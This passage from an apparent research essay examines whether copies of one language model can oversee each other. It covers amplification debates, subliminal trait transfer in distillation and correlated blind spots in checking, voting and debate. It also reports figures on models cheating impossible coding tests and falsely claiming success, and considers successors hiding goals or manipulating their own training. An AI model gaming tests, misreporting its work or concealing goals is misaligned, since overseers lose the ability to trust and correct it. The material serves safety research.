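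Christiano replied that he doesn't count on the parts' good intentions adding up. He thinks a system turns against its users because something in it is searching for results they don't want, so he wants to start with weak agents that do no such searching, combine them in ways that don't introduce it, and repeat. This reasonably answers the worry about hostile systems but offers little protection against a shared blind spot. Copies that overlook the residents' choice aren't searching for anything harmful, so they could pass every check that Christiano's argument requires.

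Yudkowsky raised a different objection that bears directly on the problem with values. Christiano had offered AlphaGo as a model for amplification, in which a search finds better Go moves than the network alone and the network learns to play them directly. Yudkowsky pointed out that the rules of Go determine who has won, so training corrects bad moves however confident the network was. He contrasted this with a network that chooses somewhat better moves when it runs for longer and is trained only to reproduce its own later conclusions. If its judgement stops improving, nothing outside the network corrects it. Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting the human think for as long as necessary. He expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each of them works only briefly.

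The care-home plan has no final score either, so how good Christiano's answer is depends on how much of the thinking the director does. If the director's judgement guides how every question is split and how the answers are combined, more rounds may well bring out what a thoughtful person would see after a month of reflection. If copies of the model do most of that work, more rounds bring out what the model would conclude after a month, and it might still miss the residents' choice.

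Yudkowsky also doubted that distillation would preserve good intentions. Each round trains an imitation of a system that is itself made of imitations, and he asked how quickly the original's good qualities would fade as the imitation became less exact. An imitation that differed from Christiano only in being slightly less intelligent would probably be fine, but one that human testers merely can't tell from the original could differ in any way the testers wouldn't notice. Christiano accepted that nobody should rely on perfect imitation. He wanted a smarter overseer to examine how a model had arrived at its answer, and suggested that the model might share weights with a second one that explains its actions. Sharing weights would probably give the second model good access to the first model's knowledge, but the second model would also be likely to overlook the same things.

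Much of the exchange was about whether hard thinking can be divided up. Yudkowsky didn't see how agents that learn algebra in a day and then stop could together invent an advanced method of optimisation. Christiano thought experiments on simpler tasks should settle this. But a shared value error is a separate problem, and even a clear success at mathematics would be little evidence of whether the same system notices what residents care about.

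### Knowledge that small pieces can't reach

Wei Dai, another critic of the scheme, argues in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that asking a human overseer only small questions cuts the system off from part of what the overseer knows. A translator can't explain everything she knows about French, and she can use much of it only when she reads a whole sentence, so a system that gives her single words loses that knowledge. Dai thinks the same is true of knowing what another person would mind, and that an overseer who handles only small pieces would take requests too literally and balance competing concerns badly.

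Christiano had already accepted the loss in the case of translation. An amplified system might lose its knowledge of French and have to look words up in a dictionary, and it could similarly learn about people from books or by asking them. Dai answered that this only moves the problem, because a system that sends an outside person long, complex messages may manipulate them unintentionally, and one that asks only small questions again misses the knowledge that such questions can't elicit.

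Dai tested the idea with the example of an AI that is told to make money and hacks into a bank, unaware that its user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence, which he expected a capable system to avoid. It would be a failure of "corrigibility", his word for staying helpful and open to correction, if the AI hid the break-in because it knew the user would stop it. He applied the same distinction to moral questions. A system that doesn't recognise an important one may do serious damage, but it has made a mistake, as a person might, and is still trying to do what its user wants.

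By this standard, approving the care-home plan would be an ordinary mistake. The position is consistent, but it means that amplification isn't guaranteed to prevent value errors of this kind, even if everything works as Christiano hopes. He wanted a system that could discuss its limitations with its user and act cautiously because of them. Dai asked how a system that improvises its picture of the user's values could know where the picture is wrong. Christiano granted that this might be hard, but saw no reason to expect a simple systematic error such as overconfidence. With copies there is some reason to expect overconfidence, because the director may take agreement among their reports as a sign that nothing is missing.

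Christiano recommends wording sub-questions to request a method together with its advantages and drawbacks, so that the same subagent works out both. His example is "What is the fastest way to make the user some toast?", which can lead a subagent to suggest a method that is fast but bad in every other respect. The director could likewise ask for a plan to reduce falls along with everything residents might dislike about it. If the copies know that people mind losing control of their day, this wording may be enough to make them mention it. But the director has to think of asking what residents might dislike, and a general request for "drawbacks" may only produce another list about infection and staff turnover.

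### What distillation passes on unseen

In the cases so far, a careful reader could in principle have found the error in the training examples by noticing what the reports say or leave out. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that distillation can also transfer traits through examples that show no sign of them, and called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers. They then train a student, which is a second instance of the same model, on the remaining replies without telling it anything about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student answers "cat" far more often than it did before the training.

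*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) demonstrates Cloud and colleagues' effect on seven further tasks and reports that a student that shares its teacher's base parameters can inherit dispositions and misalignment as well as preferences for animals. Cloud and colleagues' explanation is that when teacher and student start with the same weights, training the student on anything the teacher writes will, under suitable conditions, move it towards the teacher as a whole. They found no transfer between models with independent starting weights.

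Later work found some, though it was much weaker. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models with 160 million parameters, whose starting weights and order of training data they could vary separately. They compared students of a biased teacher with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers, and counted how many of the biased teacher's students ended up with a stronger preference than any control.

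| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also reports much weaker transfer across models. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a likely reason in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that telling a model to love cats has nearly the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to its internal activity. Training on the teacher's output installs a similar vector in the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing, the student picked up almost none of the preference. For four animals, including frogs and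 giraffes, adding the vector didn't change the model's stated preferences, and students didn't pick up those preferences. Other models represent the same concept differently, so a vector that works in one model does little in another.

Amplification distils the copies' work into a model with the same weights, the case in which traits transfer most strongly. Suppose a developer notices after several rounds that the model has come to undervalue residents' choice. The developer goes back to the original weights, takes the faulty model's reports on other subjects, deletes every sentence that plays down anyone's wishes, and trains on the rest. The new model could still pick up the same leaning. Distilling from the teacher's probabilities might be worse than distilling from its text. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) points out that the full probabilities give traits a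 richer channel. Tang and colleagues found transfer even when the student wrote the text and the teacher only supplied probabilities for each next word.

How far this applies to real training is unsettled. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on context. In one of their tests, a student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training (standing instructions given to a model before the user's question) and in 13% with no system prompt. The effect also disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights instead of only a small add-on, a method called LoRA that takes less compute. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with all weights trained, but their models were much smaller.

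The experiments are also better evidence about likings than about omissions. Blank and colleagues worked with traits that a single vector can represent, and nobody knows whether a habit of never raising a certain objection is one of those. *Beyond Owls* (2026) shows that some capabilities and hidden triggers can transfer too, and that a capability transfers more strongly when the student already has it. Training on a copy's output might therefore strengthen a leaning that the base model already has, but a single transfer from teacher to student can't show whether the leaning would keep growing over repeated rounds of amplification. Copies can share a blind spot even without subliminal learning, because they have the same weights from the start. The main lesson for a developer who has found a value error is that cleaning up a faulty model's reports may not be enough, and that it is safer to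 have someone who doesn't share the error write the training examples.

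## How much independent checking a group of copies provides

Five copies of a model will probably catch more flaws in a plan than one copy would. How many more depends on how often each copy errs and, above all, on whether the copies err on the same plans. Researchers who studied safety-critical software in the 1980s faced the same problem, and their formulas apply to copies of a language model with little change.

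### The chance that every copy misses a flaw

Suppose the care-home company collects a thousand plans, each with one serious flaw, and has n copies of the model check each plan. Let θ be the chance that one copy misses a particular flaw. It might be low for a mistake in the wage bill and high for something the model rarely thinks of. If the copies work separately, the chance that all n miss that flaw is θⁿ, so the share of flaws that the whole group misses is the average of θⁿ over all the flaws.

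A developer who knows only the average miss rate and raises it to the power n will underestimate the share of flaws that all n copies miss if some flaws are harder to see than others. Suppose 950 of the flaws have θ = 0.1 and the other 50, the shared blind spots, have θ = 1. One copy then misses 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 14.5% of the flaws. If the misses were independent, five copies would all miss 0.145⁵, or about 0.006%. They actually all miss 0.95 × 0.1⁵ + 0.05 × 1⁵, or about 5%.

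In the last column of the table, a different checker replaces one copy. This checker can detect half of the 50 hidden flaws and is as good as a copy on the rest.

| Number of checkers | Copies, if misses were independent | Copies, in fact | Copies and one different checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 14.5% | |
| 2 | 2.1% | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 0.006% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
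| 10 | 0.0000004% | 5.0% | 2.5% |

A second copy is well worth having, but after the third, more copies make almost no difference. The different checker can help even if it is much worse than a copy. Suppose it misses 60% of the ordinary flaws, so its overall miss rate is about four times a copy's. Adding it to the five copies still cuts the joint misses from 5% to 2.5%, whereas a sixth copy would cut them by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. A second different checker would help further only if it caught some of the 25 flaws that the copies and the first different checker all missed.

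All this assumes that the copies never detect the hidden flaws. If each copy independently detected them one time in ten (θ = 0.9), five copies would miss 3% of all flaws and fifty would miss only 0.03%. A small trial can't easily tell these cases apart, because even in the second case there is a 59% chance that five copies all miss a given hidden flaw.

### Programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. The method relies on the versions rarely failing on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that read radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million simulated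 cases and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 126 cases. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such cases, including two on which eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were ones many people might make. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which goes wrong when the computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Forgetting this made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. Programmers at both universities made these shared errors, although they had never worked together.

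Supporters of the method objected that the programmers were students, the program was small and the development process was too casual. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* cites a later NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, which also found that failures weren't independent. It adds that many of the joint failures in the original experiment came from faults that seemed unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs, but affected the same inputs. Two AI checkers could likewise miss the same flaw for different reasons, so counting only the mistakes that share a cause may understate how much their mistakes overlap.

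Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why this happens. In their model, θ is the share of potential programmers whose program would fail on a given input. The probability that two randomly picked programs fail together is the average of θ² over all inputs, which exceeds the square of the average θ by the variance of θ. However reliable the programs are, their failures are therefore independent only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

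In one invented distribution, programs failed on 0.02% of inputs on average, and no input caused more than a tenth of them to fail. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take five programs if failures were independent, but it took 17 under this distribution. If some inputs cause more than half of the programs to fail, adding programs can't reduce the vote's failure rate below a certain level. In one such example, seven programs had a lower failure rate than any larger number.

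Separate versions were still useful. A vote of three of Knight and Leveson's programs failed on average in about 0.004% of cases, roughly a seventeenth of the rate for a single program, although independent failures would have given about 0.0001%. A vote of three copies of one program would have gained nothing, since they would all fail on the same inputs. Copies of a language model fall somewhere between these two cases, because random sampling makes their answers vary. But they probably have more in common than the 27 students did, and so do the programs they write. Now that models can write code cheaply, people are again trying out many versions of one specification, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports. If one model writes all the versions, they may share its misunderstandings of the specification.

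Later theory supports using a different checker. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that use different methods, and shows that the difference in methods makes joint failures less likely. If one checker misses a given flaw with probability θ₁ and the other with probability θ₂, both miss it with probability θ₁θ₂. Averaged over all flaws, this probability is the product of the two average miss rates plus the covariance of θ₁ and θ₂. If one checker tends to see what the other misses, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than two independent checkers.

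Developers can't assume independence and confirm it later. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that no experiment can justify the assumption when the required failure rate is extremely low. Even for the 0.006% in the example, the company would have to test the copies on about 47,000 known flaws, and at least one copy would have to catch each flaw, for the company to be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher. A 5% blind spot should show up among a few hundred flaws, but only if the test includes flaws of that kind. People can only include flaws that somebody has noticed, and a test written by the model would probably leave out the flaws it can't detect.

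### What correlation does to a vote

The arithmetic is different when a group votes on a verdict instead of pooling its objections. Suppose each of K members is wrong with probability p. The error correlation ρ is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err together. The number of wrong votes has a variance made up of K terms of p(1 − p), one for each member, and K(K − 1) terms of ρp(1 − p), one for each ordered pair. Dividing by K² gives the variance of the share of wrong votes:

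p(1 − p) × (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K.

With independent members this would be p(1 − p)/K. K correlated members therefore reduce the random variation in the vote only as much as

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones would. Five members with ρ = 0.6 count as about 1.5. A hundred count as 1.66, and no group of any size gets past 1/ρ, which is 1.67.

Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, a proposal for recording how AI systems reason, recommend reporting this effective number instead of the headcount, and say that the value of another member depends on how much it lowers the correlation. They expect ρ to approach 1 for copies of one model, which would make a panel of copies worth little more than a single copy. They argue for this but do not measure it, and they may be too pessimistic about copies whose answers vary. In the care-home example, two copies' misses have a correlation of only 0.31, even though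 the copies share 50 blind spots.

That relatively low figure is also misleading. By the formula, five copies with ρ = 0.31 count as 2.2 independent checkers, which would together miss about 1.3% of the flaws, but the copies miss 5%. A hypothetical second model could have the same average miss rate, 14.5%, and the same correlation between copies if it always caught 65% of the flaws and missed each of the others 41% of the time. Five copies of it would together miss only 0.4% of the flaws, and ten would miss 0.005%. The correlation between pairs of checkers can therefore be the same for a model with blind spots and one that is only careless about some subjects. Chang and Chang call the use of one average correlation an approximation, and Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single coefficient could describe how programs fail together. A developer looking for blind spots would learn more from a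 list of the flaws that every copy missed.

Voting can add very little accuracy, as Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found in *SLMJury*. They had small language models judge whether answers to test questions were correct, with the reference answer provided. The best judges were right about 89% of the time. Three independent judges of that quality would reach about 97% by majority vote, but voting added only 0.06%. The five judges on the juries came from just two model families.

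### Why the first round of a discussion matters most

Members of a group can also talk before they vote. In a typical discussion, each model answers a question, reads the others' answers and answers again, for several rounds. Researchers often call this multi-agent debate, but it has no assigned sides and usually no judge. *Debate or Vote* (Choi et al., 2025) showed in a simplified mathematical model that such a discussion does not change the average chance of a correct answer.

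*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out that model in detail. It works as if each copy had a bag of balls, with one colour for each possible answer. Each copy draws a ball to choose its answer, and after each round it adds one ball for every answer given, including its own. Suppose three copies each start with six balls for the right answer and four for the wrong one. Each is right 60% of the time, so on average 1.8 of the three answers are right. Each bag then contains 13 balls, of which on average 7.8, or 60% again, are for the right answer.

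In a single discussion, the chance of a correct answer rises to 69% if all three copies answer correctly and drops to 46% if all three are wrong. These changes cancel out on average, which makes the chance a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present one. Later rounds pull the copies towards whatever the first round happened to produce, without making them right more often. If one first answer in a thousand mentions the residents' choice, on average one in a thousand will mention it after ten rounds. Choi and colleagues also proved that, on average, discussion under these conditions can't beat a majority vote on the first answers.

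The proof assumes that all the copies start with the same beliefs, read all the answers and give them equal weight. It also leaves out the quality of the arguments, so a copy that points out an arithmetic error has the same influence as a copy that repeats it. The theorem shows that any gain from discussion has to come from copies recognising the better argument. It can't show that discussion is useless, because discussion is meant to let good arguments persuade and the proof leaves that out.

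Choi and colleagues also measured accuracy over five rounds with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy stayed at 80% on medical questions and rose by one percentage point on common-sense questions. On formal logic it fell from 49% to 40%, which is worse than expected under a martingale. A stronger model may be better at recognising good arguments.

Zhu and colleagues tried two ways of improving on this. The first is to sample more initial answers than needed and start the discussion from the most varied set. This makes it more likely that at least one model begins with the right answer, but doesn't change how the later rounds work. The second is to train the models to state their confidence and take each other's into account, which helps if confident answers tend to be right. Zhu and colleagues report that their methods beat both plain discussion and majority voting on six sets of reasoning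 questions.

Shared blind spots would probably remain after both changes. A larger pool of first answers still won't include an objection that no copy raises. And if every copy is confident that the care-home plan has no further problems, taking confidence into account only strengthens their agreement.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Chang and Chang use a theorem by Robert Aumann to explain why the director may have little reason to be reassured when five copies approve the plan. People who start with the same beliefs and honestly tell each other their conclusions must eventually agree, whether or not they are right. Copies of one model roughly fit this description, so the director should expect them to agree in any case. Suppose five copies unanimously approve 98% of sound plans and 90% of plans that ignore the residents' choice. If the director initially thought a plan equally likely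 to be either, unanimous approval should raise the probability that it is sound from 50% to only 52%.

Chang and Chang acknowledge that applying Aumann's theorem to language models is an assumption. They would give agreement more weight if new evidence came up during the discussion, if the result didn't depend on who spoke first, and if an outside judge reached the same verdict. They suggest using a judge from another model family that sees only the recorded evidence. This judge should expose conclusions the evidence doesn't support. But if the record covers only falls, costs and rotas, the judge has to detect without prompting that something is missing.

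The same miscounting could affect decisions about whether an AI system is safe to release. Bowkis and colleagues discuss plans to have AI systems do much of the research on making their successors safe. Developers would combine the results into a safety assessment that estimates how likely the next system is to be pursuing a hidden goal. Their example of ten papers that share one mistaken assumption has the same structure as the thousand care-home plans.

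Suppose a paper always gives the all-clear if the successor is safe, and gives it 55% of the time if the successor is hiding a goal. An assessor who initially puts the risk of a hidden goal at 50% and treats ten all-clears as independent will lower it to 0.25%. Now suppose the 55% comes from an assumption shared by all ten papers, which has a 10% chance of being false. If the assumption is true, each paper independently has a 50% chance of missing a hidden goal, and if it is false, every paper misses it. The chance that all ten miss a hidden goal is then 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1, or about 10%, which puts the risk after ten all-clears at 9.2%. Adding more papers based on the same assumption would never lower the risk below 9%.

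Bowkis and colleagues point out that comparing papers two at a time may miss such connections. Suppose two papers are each wrong half the time, independently of each other, and a third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. Any two of the three are independent, but all three are wrong a quarter of the time instead of an eighth. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new system learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once. Relying on a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but the assessor would then have to trust whoever chose them, and that might be another copy.

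They conclude that debate and amplification in their present forms aren't suited to producing safety assessments. Debate, for instance, breaks a claim into steps that together prove it, whereas a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways. A judge could answer every base question correctly and still end up far too confident.

None of this rests on a measured correlation. It follows from arithmetic that adding up correlated evidence as if it were independent can produce overconfidence. The claim that AI research will be more correlated than human research is plausible because copies share weights and training data, but Bowkis and colleagues say only that it may be so. Human researchers also share methods and assumptions, and Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes without any contact. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from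 developers' reports, but these describe individual models. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These results are a reason to check such models' work carefully, but they don't measure whether two copies would mislead a reviewer in the same place. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI systems on sets of connected events to see whether they combine the probabilities correctly.

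## What happens when copies of one model discuss a question

Developers hope that copies of a model will correct one another's mistakes when they discuss a question and revise their answers. In experiments with small models, the copies agreed more after talking but were mostly no more accurate than copies working alone. Larger models lost many of the facts they had started with.

### How a discussion runs

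In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) used a typical protocol. Ten copies first answer a question separately, each giving brief reasoning, a final answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. In the second round, every copy receives its own previous answer and the answers, confidence scores and shortened reasoning of the other nine. It is told to evaluate their reasoning carefully, warned that they may be wrong, and allowed to keep or change its answer. The third round repeats the second. The group then adopts the most common answer, and a tie goes to the answer with the highest total confidence.

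No copy in such a discussion gains by exposing a flaw. If five copies all approve the care-home plan in the first round, none of them has a reason to look for further objections. Poor results from discussion are therefore weak evidence about debate, in which a debater can win by breaking a consensus. They are better evidence about a developer's simplest option, which is to let several copies talk and trust what they agree on.

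### How a shared view takes over

Estornell and Liu gave an early mathematical account of this danger in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024). They assume that a model's answer depends on a latent concept, an unobserved reading of the question that influences everything the model writes about it. The model gives some weight to each possible concept, and reading other copies' answers shifts those weights.

Suppose a copy starts with 60% weight on the idea that the care-home plan is about safety and cost, and 40% on the idea that it is about how people want to live. It then reads four answers, each twice as likely under the first idea as under the second. If it treats them as independent evidence, the odds rise from 1.5:1 to 24:1, and its weight on the first idea reaches 96%. But the answers came from copies that started with the same leaning, so they gave it almost no new evidence. Estornell and Liu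 concluded that a group with little variety soon settles on its initial majority view, even if that view is a shared misconception and a minority has the right answer.

Their remedies include having answers criticised and revised, and removing redundant answers before the copies read them so that four versions of one argument don't count four times. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, tested their own version of these remedies on three small models and three sets of factual questions. With the questions in their original wording, it beat plain discussion in only three of the nine combinations of model and question set. This is weak evidence against the remedies, because Kim and Torr used their version as a baseline for a rival method.

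Oh, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents*, measured how a majority grows. They used Fibonacci Nim, a game of taking objects from a pile in which mathematics determines the best move. They sampled 20 moves per position to find out how often a model chose each one, then let copies discuss the position for three rounds. Whenever a model had chosen one move more than half the time, it chose that move even more often after the discussion, whether or not the move was good. If pₜ is the probability of choosing a move after t rounds, the following formula closely fits their data:

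pₜ₊₁ = pₜ² + 2pₜ(1 − pₜ)p₀.

The formula models the discussion as a meeting of two copies. The first term is the chance that both already favour the move. The second is the chance that only one favours it and the pair then settles on it. When only one copy favours the move, the pair settles on it with probability p₀, the move's initial popularity. The formula doesn't include the move's quality.

By this formula, a view that 60% of copies hold at first reaches 74% after three rounds, and a view that 40% hold falls to 26%. An objection that 5% of copies raise falls below 0.01%, whereas in the martingale model of the previous section it would stay at 5% on average. The formula probably underestimates how often objections survive, because choosing one move in a game means giving up the others, but a copy can add an objection to its report without deleting anything.

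### Ten copies together and ten copies alone

Bertalanič and Fortuna compared discussion with self-correction, in which ten copies go through the same three rounds and the same vote, but each sees only its own previous answer. As a second control, they gave each copy reasoning about unrelated problems to read. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. The questions were maths problems with unusually large numbers and exam questions in subjects such as physics, logic and accounting. Qwen answered 1,017 maths problems, and every other combination of model and question set covered 100 questions. They ran every test three times. Conformity in the table is the rate at which copies adopted the most common answer among the other copies in the previous round.

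| Model and task | Accuracy after discussion | Accuracy after self-correction | Accuracy after unrelated reasoning | Conformity in discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 73.4% |
| Ministral-3-8B, maths | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exams | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 85.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B, exams | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 80.5% |
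| Llama-3.1-8B, exams | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% | 70.2% |

Discussion never beat self-correction, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. It also used two to three times as much text. Revising an answer helped in most cases. On maths, a single copy of Qwen was right only 25.6% of the time at its first attempt. But a copy could get most of the gain from revising without reading another copy's answer.

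Conformity can be useful when the majority is right. In Qwen's maths discussions, copies with a wrong answer corrected it 18.8% of the time, while copies with a right answer abandoned it only 6.9% of the time. But discussion can also eliminate a correct minority, which is the greater danger for blind spots. After discussion, at least one of the ten copies still had the right answer to 69% to 81% of the exam questions, depending on the model. After self-correction, the figure was 88% or 89% for all three models. A director willing to read ten reports would therefore do better to collect them before the copies talk.

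Ministral's maths results were the worst. Copies that had the right answer gave it up 70% of the time after reading the others' reasoning. Self-correction solved 100 cases that discussion didn't. In 96 of them, at least one copy had been right in the first round, and in more than half, most copies had. Reducing contact between copies doesn't help much. When each copy of Qwen saw only two others instead of nine, conformity on the maths problems was still 69%.

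A larger Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, conformed even more, at 95.4%, and scored 58.6% on maths after discussion against 63.0% after self-correction. Bertalanič and Fortuna also tried a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, which works through a problem at length before answering. Its copies changed only 2% to 6% of their answers per round. Its accuracy on exam questions was 90% after discussion and 87% after self-correction, but discussion was again slightly worse on maths. Today's leading models also reason at length, so the Qwen3-8B results may be a better guide to them than the main experiment, but they cover one model and 100 questions per task.

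An appendix reports on mixed teams, with five copies of each of two models. On maths, Qwen and Llama together scored 33.7%, worse than ten copies of either, while Llama and Ministral together scored 62.0%, far better than ten copies of either. On the exam questions, the two teams scored 48.3% and 48.0% respectively, each between the scores for ten copies of its two models. Each figure comes from a single run of 100 questions, and the results vary too much to show whether mixing models helps in general.

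### What the group loses along the way

All of these questions have a right answer. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, came closer to questions of value. They collected 710 Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing cases on which human readers disagreed, and 1,044 news articles about contested public issues. GPT-5 split each text into short facts and marked a fact as critical if omitting it could change the judgement. Human annotators agreed with these marks about 77% of the time. Each copy received some of the facts and a starting position, yes or no. The copies then discussed the case for three rounds, and a model checked which facts their responses still contained.

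Before the discussion, almost all of the critical facts appeared in at least one copy's response. The table shows how many still did after three rounds in which every copy read every other copy's response.

| Model | Moral disputes | News issues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 76.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78.3% | 71.5% |

Repeated rewriting explains only part of this loss. When copies of GPT-4.1 went through three rounds on the news issues without contact, they lost 19.2% of the critical facts, compared with 67.8% in discussion. The copies' positions also became more alike as the facts disappeared. A director who saw only the last round would see more agreement, supported by fewer facts.

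The facts that the copies kept tended to be more general than the ones they dropped. In the care-home case, one copy might start with the fact that a resident has slept until nine all her life. After three rounds, the group might report only that some residents will need time to adjust, and the director might not see that the plan takes anything away from that resident.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that some shortening is harmless, so they also tested groups on clear-cut moral cases that a single model judged correctly when it had the full text. The groups got about one in five wrong. Some of these errors may come from the way the experiment split up the facts and assigned positions, rather than from forgetting.

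The model's own opinion also strongly influenced the outcome. Wan and colleagues asked each model directly what it thought and compared its answer with the majority view of its copies after discussion. The two matched in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and on which copies could read which others' messages, compared with about half by chance. If a model undervalues freedom of choice and its developer tells two of five copies to defend that value, the group may well drift back to the model's usual view.

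A group made up of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts about news issues. When each model talked only to its own copies, the average was close to that, at 56%, and Qwen kept more than the mixed group did. Mixing models therefore did little to prevent forgetting. It might help mainly by bringing different considerations to the first round, but this experiment couldn't measure that because the researchers gave the models the facts.

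### Remedies that keep one set of weights

A developer with only one strong model can still try to make its copies differ. The simplest way is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of each next word more random. Bertalanič and Fortuna raised it from 0.4 to 0.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. The share of exam questions that at least one copy answered correctly in the first round rose from 75.3% to 80.3%, so the copies had a correct answer to discuss more often. But accuracy after discussion rose only from 60.7% to 61.7%, and on maths from 58.8% to 59.3%. Neither increase is statistically significant. By the third round, the copies agreed almost as much as they had at the lower temperature.

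Choosing varied first answers had a larger effect in experiments by Zhu and colleagues, which also used small models and factual questions. They sampled ten answers and started the discussion from the five most varied. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the chance that at least one of the five was right from 79% to 91%, though a group doesn't always adopt the right answer when one of its members starts with it. Accuracy on common-sense questions was 73% with ordinary discussion, 81% with a simple vote on the first answers, and 84% with discussion of the varied answers. On a broad set of exam questions, however, the simple vote did better, at 76% compared with 74% for the varied answers.

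A rule that favours variety would probably keep a rare report that mentions the residents' choice, but it can only select from what the copies have written. Giving the copies different prompts may change what they write. In the method that Oh and colleagues propose, a model first describes the problem in its own words and writes down a general strategy. Each copy then writes its own prompt and approaches the problem from a different angle. Copies with different prompts won more games of Nim and Fibonacci Nim than copies that shared one prompt. Across all the games tested, the full method won 19% more often than ordinary discussion. The benefit was much smaller on common-sense questions. GPT-4o-mini scored 78.9% with the method and 77.4% with ordinary discussion, while the stronger GPT-4o scored slightly lower with the method, at 83.9% compared with 84.3%.

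Assigning personalities had a different effect when Wan and colleagues told copies of GPT-4.1 to be open-minded or stubborn. Stubborn copies kept opposing positions much longer, but the group lost nearly as many facts. For example, a copy can keep rejecting the care-home plan after it has stopped mentioning the woman who sleeps until nine. Bertalanič and Fortuna suspect that personas change a copy's style more than its errors, but they call this speculative and didn't test it.

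Kim and Torr changed the copies' internal activity using the kind of steering vector described earlier for models that love cats. They wrote pairs of questions that differ only in slant, such as what evidence supports the view that the flavour enhancer MSG is harmful, and what evidence challenges it. They got the steering direction by averaging the difference in the model's internal activity between the two questions in each pair. Their method, MoLaCE, runs the model at several steering strengths in both directions and blends the predictions for each next word, giving more weight to the strengths that suit the question.

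Steering with MoLaCE raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 27% to 45% for Phi-3 Mini, from 64% to 74% for Mistral 7B, and from 49% to 51% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also made answers less dependent on wording. The share of questions Mistral answered correctly under all three wordings was 30% without steering, 12% after ordinary discussion and 59% with MoLaCE. When steered copies discussed the questions, accuracy on the original wording rose further for Phi and Llama and stayed about the same for Mistral.

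These gains are large, but the models are small and the questions are factual. Someone also has to choose the steering direction. To steer copies towards considering the residents' choice, the developer would have to write pairs of prompts that differ in how much they emphasize that choice, and a developer who knows enough to do that could ask the copies about it directly.

### Can a prompt bring out what the model never raises?

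None of these experiments tests this question directly, but the strategy prompt that Oh and colleagues used provides some evidence. In Kayles, a game of knocking down pins, Gemini 1.5 Flash found the best move in 1% of positions with a standard prompt, and in none when told to think step by step. When told to describe the game in its own words and work out a general strategy first, it found the best move in 42%. The model evidently had abilities that ordinary prompts didn't bring out.

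In Chomp, a game for which nobody knows a general winning strategy, the same prompt did no better on average than telling the model to think step by step. It also made almost no difference to Qwen3-4B, a very small model. The prompt seems to help a model use what it already knows, and does little for one that lacks the knowledge or can't apply it.

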